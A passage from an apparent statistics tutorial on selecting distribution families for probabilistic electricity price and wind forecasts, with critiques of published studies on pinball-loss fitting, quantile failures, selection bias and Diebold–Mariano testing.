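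Gebetsberger and colleagues also simulated 1,000 datasets of 5,000 observations each from a logistic distribution. When they fitted the correct family, the estimates from both methods centred on the true coefficients, and the likelihood estimates varied slightly less. When they fitted a normal, the two methods gave different estimates of the scale. If the trader's two fits differ by more than sampling error would explain, the family is probably wrong.

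Hansen and Dumitrescu (2020), in *How should parameter estimation be tailored to the objective?*, examine the trade-off more generally. In their main example, the loss rises exponentially for misses in one direction and roughly linearly in the other. The best forecast for normal data under this loss is μ + cσ²/2, where c controls the asymmetry. One can estimate μ and σ by likelihood and insert them in the formula, or search directly for the forecast value that gives the lowest average loss on past data.

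With 1,000 normal observations, the extra loss from estimation error was 12% lower with likelihood than with the direct method at a c of 1, and 65% lower at a c of 2. But the formula holds only for normal data. *Parameter Estimation with Out-of-Sample Objective* (2013), an earlier draft by the same authors, reports results at a c of 1 when the data depart slightly from normality. The two methods had the same extra loss when the resulting bias was half a standard error. Likelihood had 1.4 times the extra loss of the direct method when the bias was one standard error, and 9.5 times when it was four.

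A bias of one standard error is hard to detect, so a trader can't rely on a specification test to decide when likelihood is safe. The exponential loss also exaggerates how much precision she would lose by avoiding likelihood, since one large error can dominate a direct estimate. The CRPS grows only linearly with the error, and using it loses much less precision, as the figures for the normal show.

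When candidates are compared by average pinball loss, fitting them all by the same loss on the same grid is therefore sensible. This takes more computation than fitting by likelihood, because each optimiser step needs 99 quantiles per evening instead of one density. Starting from the likelihood estimates saves time and gives the trader both fits to compare.

### A wind study that fitted by pinball loss

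In *Probabilistic Short-Term Wind Forecasting Based on Pinball Loss Optimization*, Sun, Feng and colleagues (2018) used the pinball loss both to fit the distribution families and to choose among them. They forecast wind speed one hour ahead at seven sites, using two to four years of hourly data for each. They combined machine-learning models to produce a point forecast, which they used as the mean of the predictive distribution. The candidate families were the normal, gamma, Laplace and noncentral t, a skewed version of Student's t.

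For each training hour, they searched between 0 and 10 m/s for the standard deviation with the lowest total pinball loss over 99 percentiles. They then used support vector regression, a machine-learning method for fitting curves, to predict this standard deviation from the point forecast. They used the last third of the data as the test set. The table gives the average pinball losses, scaled by each site's maximum wind speed.

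| Site | Normal | Gamma | Laplace | Noncentral t | Quantile regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boulder | 1.74 | 1.74 | 1.72 | 1.74 | 2.22 |
| Megler | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.25 | 1.81 | 1.76 |
| Cedar Creek | 1.44 | 1.43 | 1.43 | 2.20 | 2.03 |
| Goodnoe Hills | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 2.21 | 1.96 |
| Bovina 50 | 1.86 | 1.87 | 1.85 | 2.68 | 2.56 |
| Bovina 100 | 1.69 | 1.69 | 1.68 | 3.41 | 2.44 |
| Cape May | 1.27 | 1.27 | 1.26 | 2.56 | 1.95 |

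Sun and colleagues chose the Laplace, which cut the loss by up to 35% compared with quantile regression. Its lead over the normal and gamma was never more than about 1%, and they didn't test whether chance could explain it. The Laplace had the lowest loss of the three at five sites and tied for the lowest at the other two. This is mild evidence in its favour, but the results may not be independent, since the same weather can affect several sites, and the losses are too heavily rounded to show the exact gaps.

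The point forecast mattered more than the choice among those three families. With a persistence forecast, which assumes the wind will stay as it is, the Laplace's loss at Boulder rose from 1.72 to 1.81. At Cedar Creek, persistence was the better point forecast and lowered the loss from 1.43 to 1.34.

Fitting each hour separately is less informative than it sounds. For a normal distribution and a dense grid of levels, the loss is half the CRPS. The derivative of the CRPS with respect to σ is

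2φ(z) − 1/√π,

where z is the forecast error divided by σ and φ is the standard normal density. The derivative is zero when z² = ln 2, so the best σ is about 1.2 times the absolute error. If the forecast misses by 3 m/s, the "optimal" standard deviation is 3.6 m/s, and if it happens to be exactly right, the optimum is zero. One hour's error says very little about how uncertain that hour was.

The main step is therefore the support vector regression, which estimates the typical size of errors at each forecast wind speed. It can also introduce a bias. If errors are normal with standard deviation s, the average of 1.2 times the absolute error is 0.96s, but the median is only 0.81s. Support vector regression penalises most misses in proportion to their size, which pulls its estimates towards the median, so the stated distributions may well have been too narrow. Quantile regression did have better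 coverage overall in this study, despite its higher pinball loss.

It would be simpler to write σ as a function of the point forecast and choose its coefficients to minimise the total pinball loss over all training hours. This would take one step instead of two, and the fit would minimise the same score used in the comparison.

The noncentral t may also have done poorly at six sites because of how it was parameterized. The form Sun and colleagues give has two parameters but no separate scale, and its standard deviation can never fall below 1 m/s. A version with a free scale might have scored much closer to the other families.

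### Neural networks that output a distribution

A neural network can replace the equations that a modeller writes for each parameter in GAMLSS. Marcjasz and colleagues trained networks to output the parameters of 24 distributions, one for each hour of the next day, from past prices, fuel and carbon prices, and forecasts of demand and renewable generation. They retrained the networks daily on the latest four years of German data and tested them on 554 days.

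The normal and Johnson's SU networks were fitted by likelihood and scored by average pinball loss over the 99 percentiles. The normal networks scored about €1.35 and the Johnson's SU networks about €1.30, an improvement of 3–4%. Point-forecast networks followed by quantile regression scored €1.40.

These figures come from combining four networks of each kind, which Marcjasz and colleagues had tuned independently. The scores of single networks with the same family differed by as much as 10%, so with only one network per family, luck in the tuning could easily have outweighed the difference between the families.

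Combining networks' forecasts can also change the distribution family. In one of their methods, Marcjasz and colleagues averaged the four networks' quantiles at each level. Averaging the quantiles of normal distributions gives another normal distribution, but averaging those of Johnson's SU distributions generally doesn't give another Johnson's SU. Their comparison is therefore partly between two ways of building a combined forecast.

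Brusaferri and colleagues repeated the comparison in four markets and varied how the networks scaled the prices. The conventional method scales prices by the average and standard deviation of the whole training set. The alternative rescales each window of recent data by its own average and spread, then converts the forecast distribution back to the original scale. The table shows average pinball losses in euros for the volatile year from July 2022 to June 2023.

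| Market | Normal, whole-sample scaling | Johnson's SU, whole-sample scaling | Normal, window scaling | Johnson's SU, window scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 11.82 | 10.71 | 9.70 | 9.54 |
| Germany | 11.97 | 9.39 | 9.09 | 9.22 |
| Spain | 6.21 | 6.14 | 6.00 | 6.04 |
| Stockholm | 15.79 | 14.53 | 12.81 | 12.26 |

With whole-sample scaling, Johnson's SU beat the normal by 22% in Germany. With window scaling, the normal was slightly ahead in Germany and Spain, but Johnson's SU kept a lead of about 4% in Stockholm. Much of the apparent advantage of Johnson's SU in Germany came from compensating for badly scaled prices, just as a t distribution can compensate for a missing wind forecast.

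Both studies fitted the distributions by likelihood but compared them by pinball loss, and this mismatch can put the normal distribution at a disadvantage. Neither study shows how large the gap would have been if the networks had minimised the pinball loss directly.

### Forecasting the quantiles directly

A forecaster can also do without a family and train a model to output quantiles directly, by minimising the pinball loss at each quantile level. Several large forecasting models have recently adopted this approach. They are *foundation models*, trained on huge collections of time series so that they can forecast a new series without being fitted to it.

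Liu, Aksu and colleagues (2025) replaced a mixture of distributions with the nine deciles in *Moirai 2.0*, after finding the mixture less effective in practice and complicated to train. Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues (2026) made the same change in *Toto 2.0* because their mixture of t distributions became unstable in larger models and diverged when predictions approached zero. They describe quantile outputs as standard among leading models. *Time Flies When You Parallelise* (2026) also trains a model on nine quantile levels with the pinball loss.

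The pinball loss helps keep training stable because its slope with respect to the forecast is either −τ or 1 − τ, however large the miss, so an extreme outcome can't produce an enormous correction. Khwaja and colleagues point out that the slope therefore gives the direction of a miss but not its size, which is partly why they changed their optimisation method.

None of this proves that quantile outputs forecast better than a good distribution family. Both teams also changed several other things, and Liu and colleagues attribute most of their improvement to a new network architecture and a new way of extending forecasts over several steps. Benchmarks such as GIFT-Eval also score the nine deciles, so these models train on almost the same score that the benchmarks use to rank them.

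One drawback of quantile outputs is that nine deciles don't describe how prices are distributed above the 90% quantile. According to *Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage* (2026), Moirai 2.0 can produce finer levels by feeding its deciles back into the model. The model generates nine more values from each decile and takes its quantiles from the resulting 81.

This method still cuts off the tails. Suppose a series moves by a standard normal amount at each step and the model's deciles are perfect. The highest of the 81 values two steps ahead is then 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56, which is only the 96.5% quantile of the true distribution. A trader who needs the 99% quantile has to train a model on that level or assume a shape for the tail.

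Separately estimated quantiles can also cross. If a model puts the 80% quantile at €110 and the 90% quantile at €107, no distribution matches both, and *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (2026) warns that such outputs may not define a valid forecast. Khwaja and colleagues sort the quantiles into increasing order. Sorting never worsens an equally weighted pinball score, and here it lowers the sum of the two losses by 0.1 × 3 = €0.30, whatever the price.

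Estimating quantiles without assuming a family is also less precise, especially in the tails. If prices are normal, minimising the pinball loss at the 90% level requires about 1.6 times as many evenings of data to estimate that quantile as precisely as calculating it from the estimated mean and standard deviation. At the 99% level, it requires about 3.8 times as many. In a year of evenings, only three or four prices should exceed the 99% quantile.

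Foundation models can have enough data to learn many distribution shapes without assuming one. Liu and colleagues, for example, trained on about 295 billion observations. A trader with a few years of prices has more to gain from assuming a family, and in the German study, networks with parametric outputs beat those that used quantile regression. Quantile regression with the same explanatory variables is still a useful benchmark. If it clearly beats every family on the shortlist, the shortlist probably lacks a suitable shape.

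## Comparing the fitted families on held-out data

Abramova and Bunn compared fitted families in this way when forecasting *price spreads* in the German day-ahead electricity market. A spread is the price in one hour of the day minus the price in a later hour. A battery owner who charges at 3 a.m. and discharges at 8 p.m. earns the difference between the two prices, so she needs to forecast it. The 24 hourly prices give 276 pairs of hours, and Abramova and Bunn chose a distribution family separately for each.

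Their procedure had six steps:

1. Divide just over five years of daily spreads by date into the first 60% for fitting, the next 20% for choosing a family (the *validation* days) and the last 20% for a final check.
2. Fit seven four-parameter families to the first part with constant parameters, and screen them by AIC, a criterion based on likelihood.
3. Refit the remaining families with explanatory variables in the equation for every parameter.
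4. On each validation day, compute 99 quantiles from each family's predictive distribution and score them with the pinball loss.
5. For each spread, choose the family with the lowest total over the 383 validation days.
6. Forecast the last 383 days with the chosen family and compare it with the normal.

### Why the split follows the calendar

A split by date matches how a trader works, since she always forecasts later days from earlier ones. Suppose she instead picked her test days at random from Spanish prices for 2020 to 2022, when the yearly average rose from €34 to €112 and then to €168. She would fit every family partly on days from 2022 and test it on the days in between. The fits would reflect price levels that nobody knew in 2021, so the test would understate how badly each family forecasts when the market changes.

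The validation days all come from a single period, which may be unusual. Ciarreta and colleagues tested their models over a longer period, refitting them every day on the latest 730 days and forecasting three years of Spanish prices one day at a time.

Abramova and Bunn refitted their models daily only for the final check. On the validation days they used one set of coefficients throughout, so by the end the coefficients were more than a year old. A family that needs frequent refitting could lose that comparison and still be the best choice for a trader who refits every morning. But the final check, with only one family per spread, took 216 hours on eight processor cores. At that rate, daily refits of six families would take about 54 days, and weekly refits about eight days.

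Even when the data are split by date, a forecast may use information the trader couldn't have had. German grid operators publish their wind and solar forecasts at 18:00, six hours after the auction for the next day closes (Genov, Martinez Alonso and Bergmeir, 2026, *EnergyBench*). Several price studies have still used such forecasts as inputs. This makes every family look sharper than it would be in practice. It may also change which family scores best, because better inputs leave less unexplained variation for a flexible shape to describe.

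The last 20% of days has to stay untouched until the trader has chosen a family, because the validation days influence that choice. The family with the lowest validation loss wins partly by luck, so that loss is too low an estimate of its loss on new days. If she looks at the final days, dislikes the result and picks another family, those days have also influenced the choice, and she has no data left for an unbiased test.

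### The AIC screen

The Akaike information criterion, or AIC, is

AIC = 2k − 2 log L,

where k is the number of fitted parameters and L is the highest likelihood that the family reaches on the data. Lower is better. The term 2k corrects for the fact that the family has been scored on the same data that it was fitted to. If the family is roughly right, fitting k parameters makes the log-likelihood too high by about k on average, compared with new data from the same source. AIC divided by twice the number of observations is therefore an estimate of the average log score on new data.

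Suppose a normal distribution reaches a log-likelihood of −4,600 on 1,150 days and a four-parameter family reaches −4,590. Their AICs are 9,204 and 9,188, so the four-parameter family is better by this criterion. Because it has two extra parameters, it had to raise the log-likelihood by more than 2 to achieve a lower AIC.

All seven of Abramova and Bunn's families have four parameters, so the penalty was 8 for each and did not affect the ranking. Their screen therefore compared only likelihoods on the training data. It also used constant parameters, so it compared how well the families fit a histogram of past spreads, which is a poor guide to tomorrow's distribution.

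It did little harm, because Abramova and Bunn used it only to drop the original version of Johnson's SU, which never came first. Its zero wins are not evidence about its shape. The two versions of Johnson's SU contain exactly the same distributions, described by different parameters, so with constant parameters their highest likelihoods are equal. The original version presumably lost on ties or because the optimiser stopped before reaching the maximum. The versions start to differ only when the parameters depend on explanatory variables, and the screen removed the original before that stage.

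### The regressions and the winners

In the main comparison, each of the four parameters had its own equation with eight explanatory variables. These were the previous spread, gas and coal prices, a marker for weekends and holidays, the differences in forecast wind, solar output and demand between the two hours, and a term combining the level of demand with its change. Abramova and Bunn repeatedly removed the least significant variable and refitted until every remaining one was significant at the 5% level. They dropped a family for any spread where its fit failed to converge.

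The table shows the number of spreads on which each family scored best under each of three criteria. RMSE is the root mean squared error, computed here using the mean of the predictive distribution as the forecast.

| Family | AIC, training days | RMSE, validation days | Pinball loss, validation days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skew-t type 5 (ST5) | 74 | 110 | 123 |
| Skew-t type 1 (ST1) | 68 | 11 | 33 |
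| Skew-t type 2 (ST2) | 33 | 60 | 27 |
| Johnson's SU | 49 | 49 | 22 |
| Johnson's SU, original version | 0 | dropped | dropped |
| Skew power exponential type 1 (SEP1) | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Skew power exponential type 2 (SEP2) | 14 | 21 | 45 |

(The RMSE counts add up to 282 instead of 276, perhaps because of ties.)

ST5 ranked first under all three criteria. It had the lowest pinball loss on 123 spreads, where its loss averaged 4.84% below the runner-up's. Where another family had the lowest loss, that family's loss averaged 1.44% below the runner-up's.

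The rankings of the other families changed considerably. ST1 fell from 68 wins under AIC to 33 under the pinball loss, while SEP2 rose from 14 to 45. This may be partly because two proper scores can rank imperfect forecasts differently, as Waghmare and Ziegel point out. But the two columns also differ in the days they cover and in whether the parameters could vary, so we can't tell how much of the change comes from the score.

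### Why RMSE can't judge the shape

The RMSE of the mean depends only on the forecast mean. If the trader forecasts a mean of €90, her RMSE is the same whether her standard deviation is €5, €20 or €200.

Abramova and Bunn argue that RMSE reflects the entire distribution because, in most of their families, all four parameters enter the formula for the mean. This argument is weak, since very different parameters can give the same mean. In these families the mean is μ + σm, where m depends on the two shape parameters. With shape parameters that give m = 0.5, the mean is zero both for μ = −5 and σ = 10 and for μ = −10 and σ = 20, although the second distribution is twice as wide.

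RMSE and similar measures can miss large differences between families in the tails, as Spanish prices show. Ciarreta and colleagues found nearly equal average absolute errors for the point forecasts, €19.44 for the normal and €19.39 for Johnson's SU with all four parameters varying. At the 1% level, in the lower tail, the normal's pinball loss was 1.87, which is 65% higher than the 1.13 for Johnson's SU.

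RMSE is still a useful check on the equations. If one family's RMSE is much higher than the others', its fit is probably faulty, and its pinball loss will be higher for reasons that have little to do with the distribution's shape.

### When a quantile can't be computed

The weak point of the comparison is its handling of days when the software failed to compute an extreme quantile. Abramova and Bunn first dropped the 1% and 99% levels and tried again with the other 97. If that failed, they also dropped the 2% and 98% levels, which left 95. If that failed too, they left out the day for that family.

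Omitting levels changes the score even if the forecast stays the same. The next table shows the expected pinball loss of a correct standard normal forecast.

| Levels | Average over levels | Change | Sum over levels | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.2849 | | 28.20 | |
| 97 | 0.2902 | +1.9% | 28.15 | −0.2% |
| 95 | 0.2953 | +3.7% | 28.05 | −0.5% |

The average rises because the omitted levels have the smallest expected losses. The result hardly depends on assuming a normal distribution. For a Laplace distribution, the increases are 1.8% and 3.5%.

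These changes are larger than the 1.44% by which most families other than ST5 won. If a family were scored on only 95 levels on four typical days in ten, its average loss would rise by about 1.5%, enough to turn a typical narrow win into a defeat. If the losses were summed, missing levels would slightly improve its score. Abramova and Bunn write that they averaged the losses, but their printed formula is a sum, so the direction of the effect is uncertain. They don't report how many days they scored on 97 or 95 levels.

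Abramova and Bunn report that ST1 and ST2 failed often, whereas ST5 and Johnson's SU always produced their quantiles. A simple explanation is that Johnson's SU has an exact quantile formula, the sinh recipe given earlier, and ST5's quantiles follow from those of the beta distribution, which standard software computes reliably. For the others, the computer has to search for the price at which F reaches the required level. The failures may therefore be due more to the software than to the shapes of the distributions.

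This probably doesn't explain ST5's success. If the scores were averages, ST5 avoided a penalty that its rivals sometimes incurred, but Johnson's SU avoided it too and won the fewest spreads. ST5's average lead of 4.84% is also larger than the 3.7% that a rival would lose by having 95 levels every day. Many of the close results could still have gone the other way.

Omitting whole days can matter more. Suppose a family has a loss of €2 on 380 days and €12 on three days with price spikes, for an average of €2.08. If the quantile search fails on those three days and the evaluator leaves them out, the average falls to €2.00, nearly 4% lower. This is a realistic danger because the search is most likely to fail when the fitted parameters are extreme, which tends to happen on unusual days.

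Both the preprint, *Estimating Dynamic Conditional Spread Densities to Optimise Daily Storage Trading of Electricity* (2019), and the published article also print a formula for the loss that divides the weight by the distance between quantile and outcome instead of multiplying the two. As printed, a miss of €1 at level 0.9 would give a loss of 0.9, and a miss of €10 a loss of only 0.09. The article's text describes a loss that grows with the distance, as the usual pinball loss does, so the formula is most likely a misprint and a replication would need to multiply.

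### Rules for failures

The best remedy is to compute the missing quantiles by bisection. F never decreases, so the trader can start with one price on each side of the quantile and repeatedly halve the gap between them. Twenty halvings reduce a gap of €10,000 to about one cent. This works whenever the software can compute F accurately in the tails. If it can't, she should drop the affected levels for every family on every day.

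A family may also produce no forecast at all on some days. Benchmarks treat such failures in different ways:

- *fev-bench* (2025) gives a failed model the error of a fixed baseline, which repeats the value from one season earlier.
- Genov and colleagues leave the model out of that day's ranking and show the failure publicly. They consider this defensible only because they run every model themselves, so nobody can skip the difficult days.
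- Predico, a platform that accepts forecasts from outside, assigns a missing one the 75th percentile of that day's scores.

Leaving out the days when a family produces no forecast is risky, even though the trader runs all the families herself and has no reason to cheat, because a family can fail on the difficult days. Using the normal distribution's forecast on those days gives every day a score. It is also closer to what she would do in practice, since she would still have to bid if the skew-t failed at 11:55.

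A failed fit can still produce a number. When Ciarreta and colleagues held the shape parameters of Johnson's SU constant, its loss at the 1% level was 3.53, the worst of any model. When all parameters varied, the loss was 1.13. The reported standard deviation was 2.35 for the first figure and 0.02 for the second, which suggests that a few wild forecasts produced much of the larger loss. A trader could guard against this by switching to the normal distribution whenever a forecast's mean lies outside the market's legal price limits. That is reasonable if she writes down the rule in advance and applies it to every family.

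A fair comparison therefore needs a few rules, which she should fix before computing any scores:

1. Score every family on the same days and the same quantile levels.
2. Average over levels and days, and check that each family's average covers the same number of losses.
3. Replace a missing forecast by a stated fallback, and never drop it silently.
4. Report the number of failures for each family, and name the families excluded at the start.
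5. Repeat the comparison using only the days on which every family worked. If the winner changes, the treatment of failures has decided the result.

Ciarreta and colleagues excluded several families at the outset because the fits didn't converge. This let them compare the same families for all 24 hours without gaps, but they don't name the excluded families, so a reader can't tell whether a strong candidate is missing.

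### The last 383 days

For the final check, Abramova and Bunn refitted each spread's chosen family every day on the latest 1,534 days. They compared it only with a normal distribution built in the same way. The chosen family had the lower pinball loss for 258 of the 276 spreads.

Thirteen of those wins came from spreads where the normal forecast was missing on more than 200 days, and Abramova and Bunn counted these as wins for the chosen family. When the chosen family had too many gaps, as it did for four spreads, they called its forecasts unavailable. For the spread between hours 2 and 3, both families' forecasts were missing.

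The 13 wins over missing competitors should not count, because they are not evidence of a better forecast. Removing them leaves 245 wins in 263 comparisons, or 93%, almost the same share as before.

The spread between hours 2 and 3 also shows why failures are worth examining. Abramova and Bunn report that a third of its values were exactly zero. No continuous family can describe that, because a continuous distribution gives any single value a probability of zero. The trader would need a model that combines a probability of an exact zero with a distribution for the other values.

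Abramova and Bunn also used the Diebold–Mariano test to check whether each lead over the normal could be due to chance. The chosen family was significantly better for 161 spreads at the 5% level and for another 15 at the 10% level. The table combines these two groups and breaks the results down by family.

| Chosen family | Spreads | Significantly better than the normal | No significant difference | Not tested |
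|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST5 | 123 | 106 | 15 | 2 |
| SEP2 | 45 | 16 | 8 | 21 |
| ST1 | 33 | 13 | 8 | 9 |
| ST2 | 27 | 18 | 4 | 5 |
| SEP1 | 26 | 14 | 4 | 8 |
| Johnson's SU | 22 | 9 | 9 | 4 |

(Three of the ST1 spreads don't appear in the reported results.)

ST5 was significantly better than the normal distribution in 88% of its tested spreads, compared with 68% for the other families together. This may be because ST5 was chosen for the spreads furthest from normal, rather than because it is the better family. The untested spreads each had at least one missing forecast, and they included nearly half of the spreads assigned to SEP2. That is a drawback for anyone who needs a forecast every day, whatever SEP2's pinball loss.

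The 276 results are also far from independent. On any day, the 23 spreads between the first hour and each later hour determine all the others, so an evening price spike affects many spreads at once. Genov and colleagues account for similar dependence by resampling whole days when they estimate the uncertainty of their rankings, because contests on the same day share the same weather and tend to be won or lost together.

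### One family for all spreads or one for each

Abramova and Bunn suggest that ST5 could serve as a general choice for all spreads. The spreads' skewness ranges from −8.31 to 7.85, and their excess kurtosis (a measure of tail weight that is zero for the normal distribution) ranges from 3.8 to 140. These differences are a reason to choose a family separately for each spread, but they don't necessarily require it, because a four-parameter family can already be skewed either way and have heavier or lighter tails.

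A single family is easier to program and check, and choosing it requires one decision based on all the data instead of 276 decisions based on 383 days each. ST5 also had no quantile failures on the validation days.

The published margins give only a lower bound on the accuracy the trader would give up by using ST5 everywhere. ST5 was the runner-up in about a third of the 153 spreads it didn't win, so it ranked first or second in roughly 174 spreads and third or lower in about 102. If it had been the runner-up in all 153, using it everywhere would have raised the pinball loss by about 1.44% on those spreads, or 0.8% averaged over all 276. The true increase on the validation days must be larger, but calculating it requires the losses for the spreads where ST5 ranked third or lower.

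Abramova and Bunn could have settled the matter by running ST5 on all spreads over the last 383 days and comparing its forecasts with those from the separately chosen families. They already had ST5 forecasts for 123 spreads. Forecasting the other 153 at the speed of their final check would have taken about 120 hours.

The trader choosing one family for many series needs a better summary than the number of series each family wins. A family that comes a close second on every series has no wins, but it may be the safest choice. In EnergyBench, one model based on decision trees had a lower error than the grid operators' forecasts in only 44% of their wind and solar comparisons, but its overall error was about the same.

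If losses in euros were added up over all spreads, the most volatile spreads would dominate the total. Genov and colleagues instead add up a model's errors for each series over all days and divide by the baseline's total for the same days. They then take the geometric mean of these ratios across series. In a comparison of distribution families, the normal could be the baseline.

Taking the ratio before averaging over days can reverse the ranking. Suppose the normal has a loss of €4 on each of nine days and €0.10 on a calm tenth day, while a skew-t has losses of €3 and €0.50. The average of the ten daily ratios is 1.18, so the skew-t looks 18% worse. The ratio of the totals is 27.5/36.1 = 0.76, so the skew-t is actually 24% better. The geometric mean then lets a halved loss on one spread offset a doubled loss on another. *fev-bench* also uses the geometric mean, and limits each ratio to between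 0.01 and 100 so that one extreme value can't decide the ranking.

A sensible compromise is to use the best overall family by default and switch for a particular spread only if another family beats it there by a clear margin, such as two standard errors. The forecaster should set the margin before looking at the results.

### The optimism of picking the best

When someone picks the best of several candidates by a noisy score, the winner's score is too good on average. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, note that the usual measures of uncertainty are then invalid for the winner. *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics* (2023) points out that choosing by an information criterion such as AIC has the same effect as choosing by a score on validation data.

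Suppose six families are equally good, and chance moves each one's average validation loss by a standard error of 1%, independently of the others. (Luck that affects all the families equally cancels out of the comparison.) On average, the winner will look about 1.3% better than it really is and lead the runner-up by about 0.6%. For chance alone to produce an average lead of 1.44%, the standard error would have to be about 2.3%. Abramova and Bunn give no standard errors for their validation margins, so it is hard to say how much of the 1.44% is luck.

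The bias shrinks quickly when one candidate is clearly better. With two equally good families and the same 1% standard error, the winner looks 0.56% too good on average. If one of them is truly 3% better, the bias is only about 0.06%, because the same family wins almost every time. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) reaches the same general conclusion, that the bias builds up while the candidates are close and becomes negligible once a leader has emerged.

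Choosing a family separately for each of the 276 spreads is therefore risky mainly where the families' scores are close. The trader would add up many small leads and expect an improvement that partly disappears on new days. She can measure how much disappears by comparing the chosen families' average lead over ST5 on the validation days with their average lead on the final days.

The trader can use the final days for this only once, and published datasets also become less reliable as tests when reused. Genov and colleagues warn that researchers who reuse a test set across many studies end up selecting models and settings on it. Their benchmark avoids this by collecting every forecast before the auction closes, when the outcomes don't yet exist. The trader can do the same with her two or three best families by storing their forecasts each morning before noon. This takes almost no work, but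 she has to wait a year for 365 new cases.

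## Testing the difference and checking the winner

The family with the lowest average loss on the held-out evenings may lead only by luck. The Diebold–Mariano test, which Abramova and Bunn used to compare their chosen families with the normal, measures how easily luck could explain such a lead. Even if the lead is significant, all five families may forecast poorly, so the trader also has to check the winner by itself to see whether its probabilities can be trusted.

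### The Diebold–Mariano test

Diebold and Mariano published the test in 1995. It needs only two series of losses on the same evenings, however the forecasters produced their forecasts. To compare the normal with Johnson's SU, the trader takes four steps:

1. On each evening, subtract the average pinball loss of Johnson's SU from that of the normal. The result is the loss differential d, which is positive when Johnson's SU did better.
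2. Average the differentials over all n evenings to get d̄.
3. Estimate the standard error of d̄, allowing for dependence between neighbouring evenings.
4. Divide d̄ by its standard error.

In symbols,

DM = d̄ / √(V/n), where V = γ₀ + 2(w₁γ₁ + w₂γ₂ + ...).

Here γ₀ is the variance of the differentials, γ₁ is the covariance between differentials one evening apart, γ₂ between those two evenings apart, and so on. The weights w shrink to zero as the gap grows, which limits the noise from estimating many covariances. V is the *long-run variance*. If the two families have the same expected loss and the series is long, DM roughly follows a standard normal distribution, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

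The next table has invented losses in euros for ten evenings.

| Evening | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4.1 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 4.4 | 8.7 | 6.1 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| Johnson's SU | 3.6 | 5.6 | 4.6 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 4.3 | 8.1 | 5.6 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| d | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.2 |

The average differential is €0.20 and γ₀ is 0.130. If the evenings were independent, the standard error would be √(0.130/10) = 0.114 and DM would be 1.75. But good and bad evenings for Johnson's SU come in runs, so γ₁ is positive, at 0.053. With a weight of ½ on γ₁ and none on longer gaps, V is 0.130 + 2 × ½ × 0.053 = 0.183. The standard error rises to 0.135 and DM falls to 1.48.

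The statistic falls because neighbouring evenings are similar and so provide less evidence than independent ones would. *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (2026) notes that when two models reduce the average loss equally, the reductions can still differ in statistical significance because one model's gains are more variable or more persistent.

Ten evenings are too few to rely on the normal approximation. A standard correction multiplies DM by

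√((n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n)/n),

where h is the number of steps ahead, and takes critical values from a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. With h = 1, it lowers DM from 1.48 to 1.40, which gives a p-value of 0.19. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026) uses the factor for inflation forecasts with just over 200 observations. For a full year of one-day-ahead forecasts the factor is 0.999, so it hardly matters.

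Allowing for dependence can change the result even with a full year of data. Suppose Johnson's SU leads by an average of €0.10 over 365 evenings, and the differentials have a standard deviation of €0.90 and correlations of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 at one, two and three evenings apart. If the trader treats the evenings as independent, DM is 2.12 and the lead is significant. One estimator that Lerch and colleagues describe would give these correlations weights of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. V is then 70% larger, DM is 1.63 and the p-value is 0.10. If nothing else changed, she would need about 530 evenings for a lead of this size to be significant.

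Software may leave out the covariances by default. The version of the test in R's forecast package, which *Matrix-Aware Proper Scoring Rules and Significance Testing for Correlation and Covariance Forecasts* (2026) reproduces in Python, uses only γ₀ for one-step-ahead forecasts, because ideal forecasts of this kind have independent errors. Fitted families are rarely ideal, so the trader should plot the correlations of her differentials before accepting that default.

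A trader who forecasts all 24 hours of the next day can add up the day's losses and test one loss differential per day, since the hours are not independent. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (2026) similarly averages the differences across cities for each date, because nearby cities share weather systems.

### What the test assumes

The test assumes that the differentials have a stable mean and variance, and that the dependence between them fades as they get further apart in time. The first assumption may not hold for electricity prices, because differentials in euros probably grow when prices rise as sharply as they did in Spain. In a plot of the running total of d, a steady climb suggests a lasting advantage, whereas a line that is flat except for two jumps means that two episodes decided the comparison.

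The test compares fitted forecasts, so estimation error affects the result. If the skew-t loses to the normal, its shape may be wrong, or four years of data may be too little to estimate its extra parameters well. This is the right comparison for a trader who has to use the fitted forecasts, but it doesn't show how the families would compare if their parameters were known exactly.

A non-significant result doesn't show that two families are equally good. In the one-year example, the 95% confidence interval for the lead runs from about −€0.02 to €0.22. If €0.22 an evening would matter to the trader, the test hasn't answered her question. Two different families are also unlikely to be exactly equally good, so with enough evenings she would find a significant difference, possibly one too small to matter.

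### Many candidates and repeated looks

Comparing five families means testing ten pairs. If all five were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would give a much greater than 5% chance of at least one "significant" difference. A simple remedy is to require a p-value below 0.5% for each pair, which keeps that chance at or below 5% but makes real differences harder to find.

Hansen and colleagues proposed the *model confidence set*, which compares all the candidates at once. The trader first tests whether all five families have the same expected loss. If the test rejects equality, she removes the worst family and tests the remaining four, continuing until the test no longer rejects. To estimate how large a gap chance would produce, she can repeatedly resample blocks of consecutive evenings, which preserves the runs in the losses. She has to keep each evening's five losses together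 so that the resampled data also preserve the evenings that were hard to forecast for every family.

*Sequential model confidence sets* (2024) describes the result as a set of flexible size that contains the best models with a chosen level of confidence. If the evidence is weak, all five families may remain in the set. The trader could then reasonably choose the normal distribution because it is easiest to fit, even if another family scored a few cents better.

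Checking the results repeatedly causes a similar problem. Suppose two families are equally good, evenings are independent, and the trader runs a 5% test at the end of every month. The chance that at least one of the year's 12 tests will be significant is about one in five, so if she stops at the first significant result, her real error rate is about four times the stated 5%.

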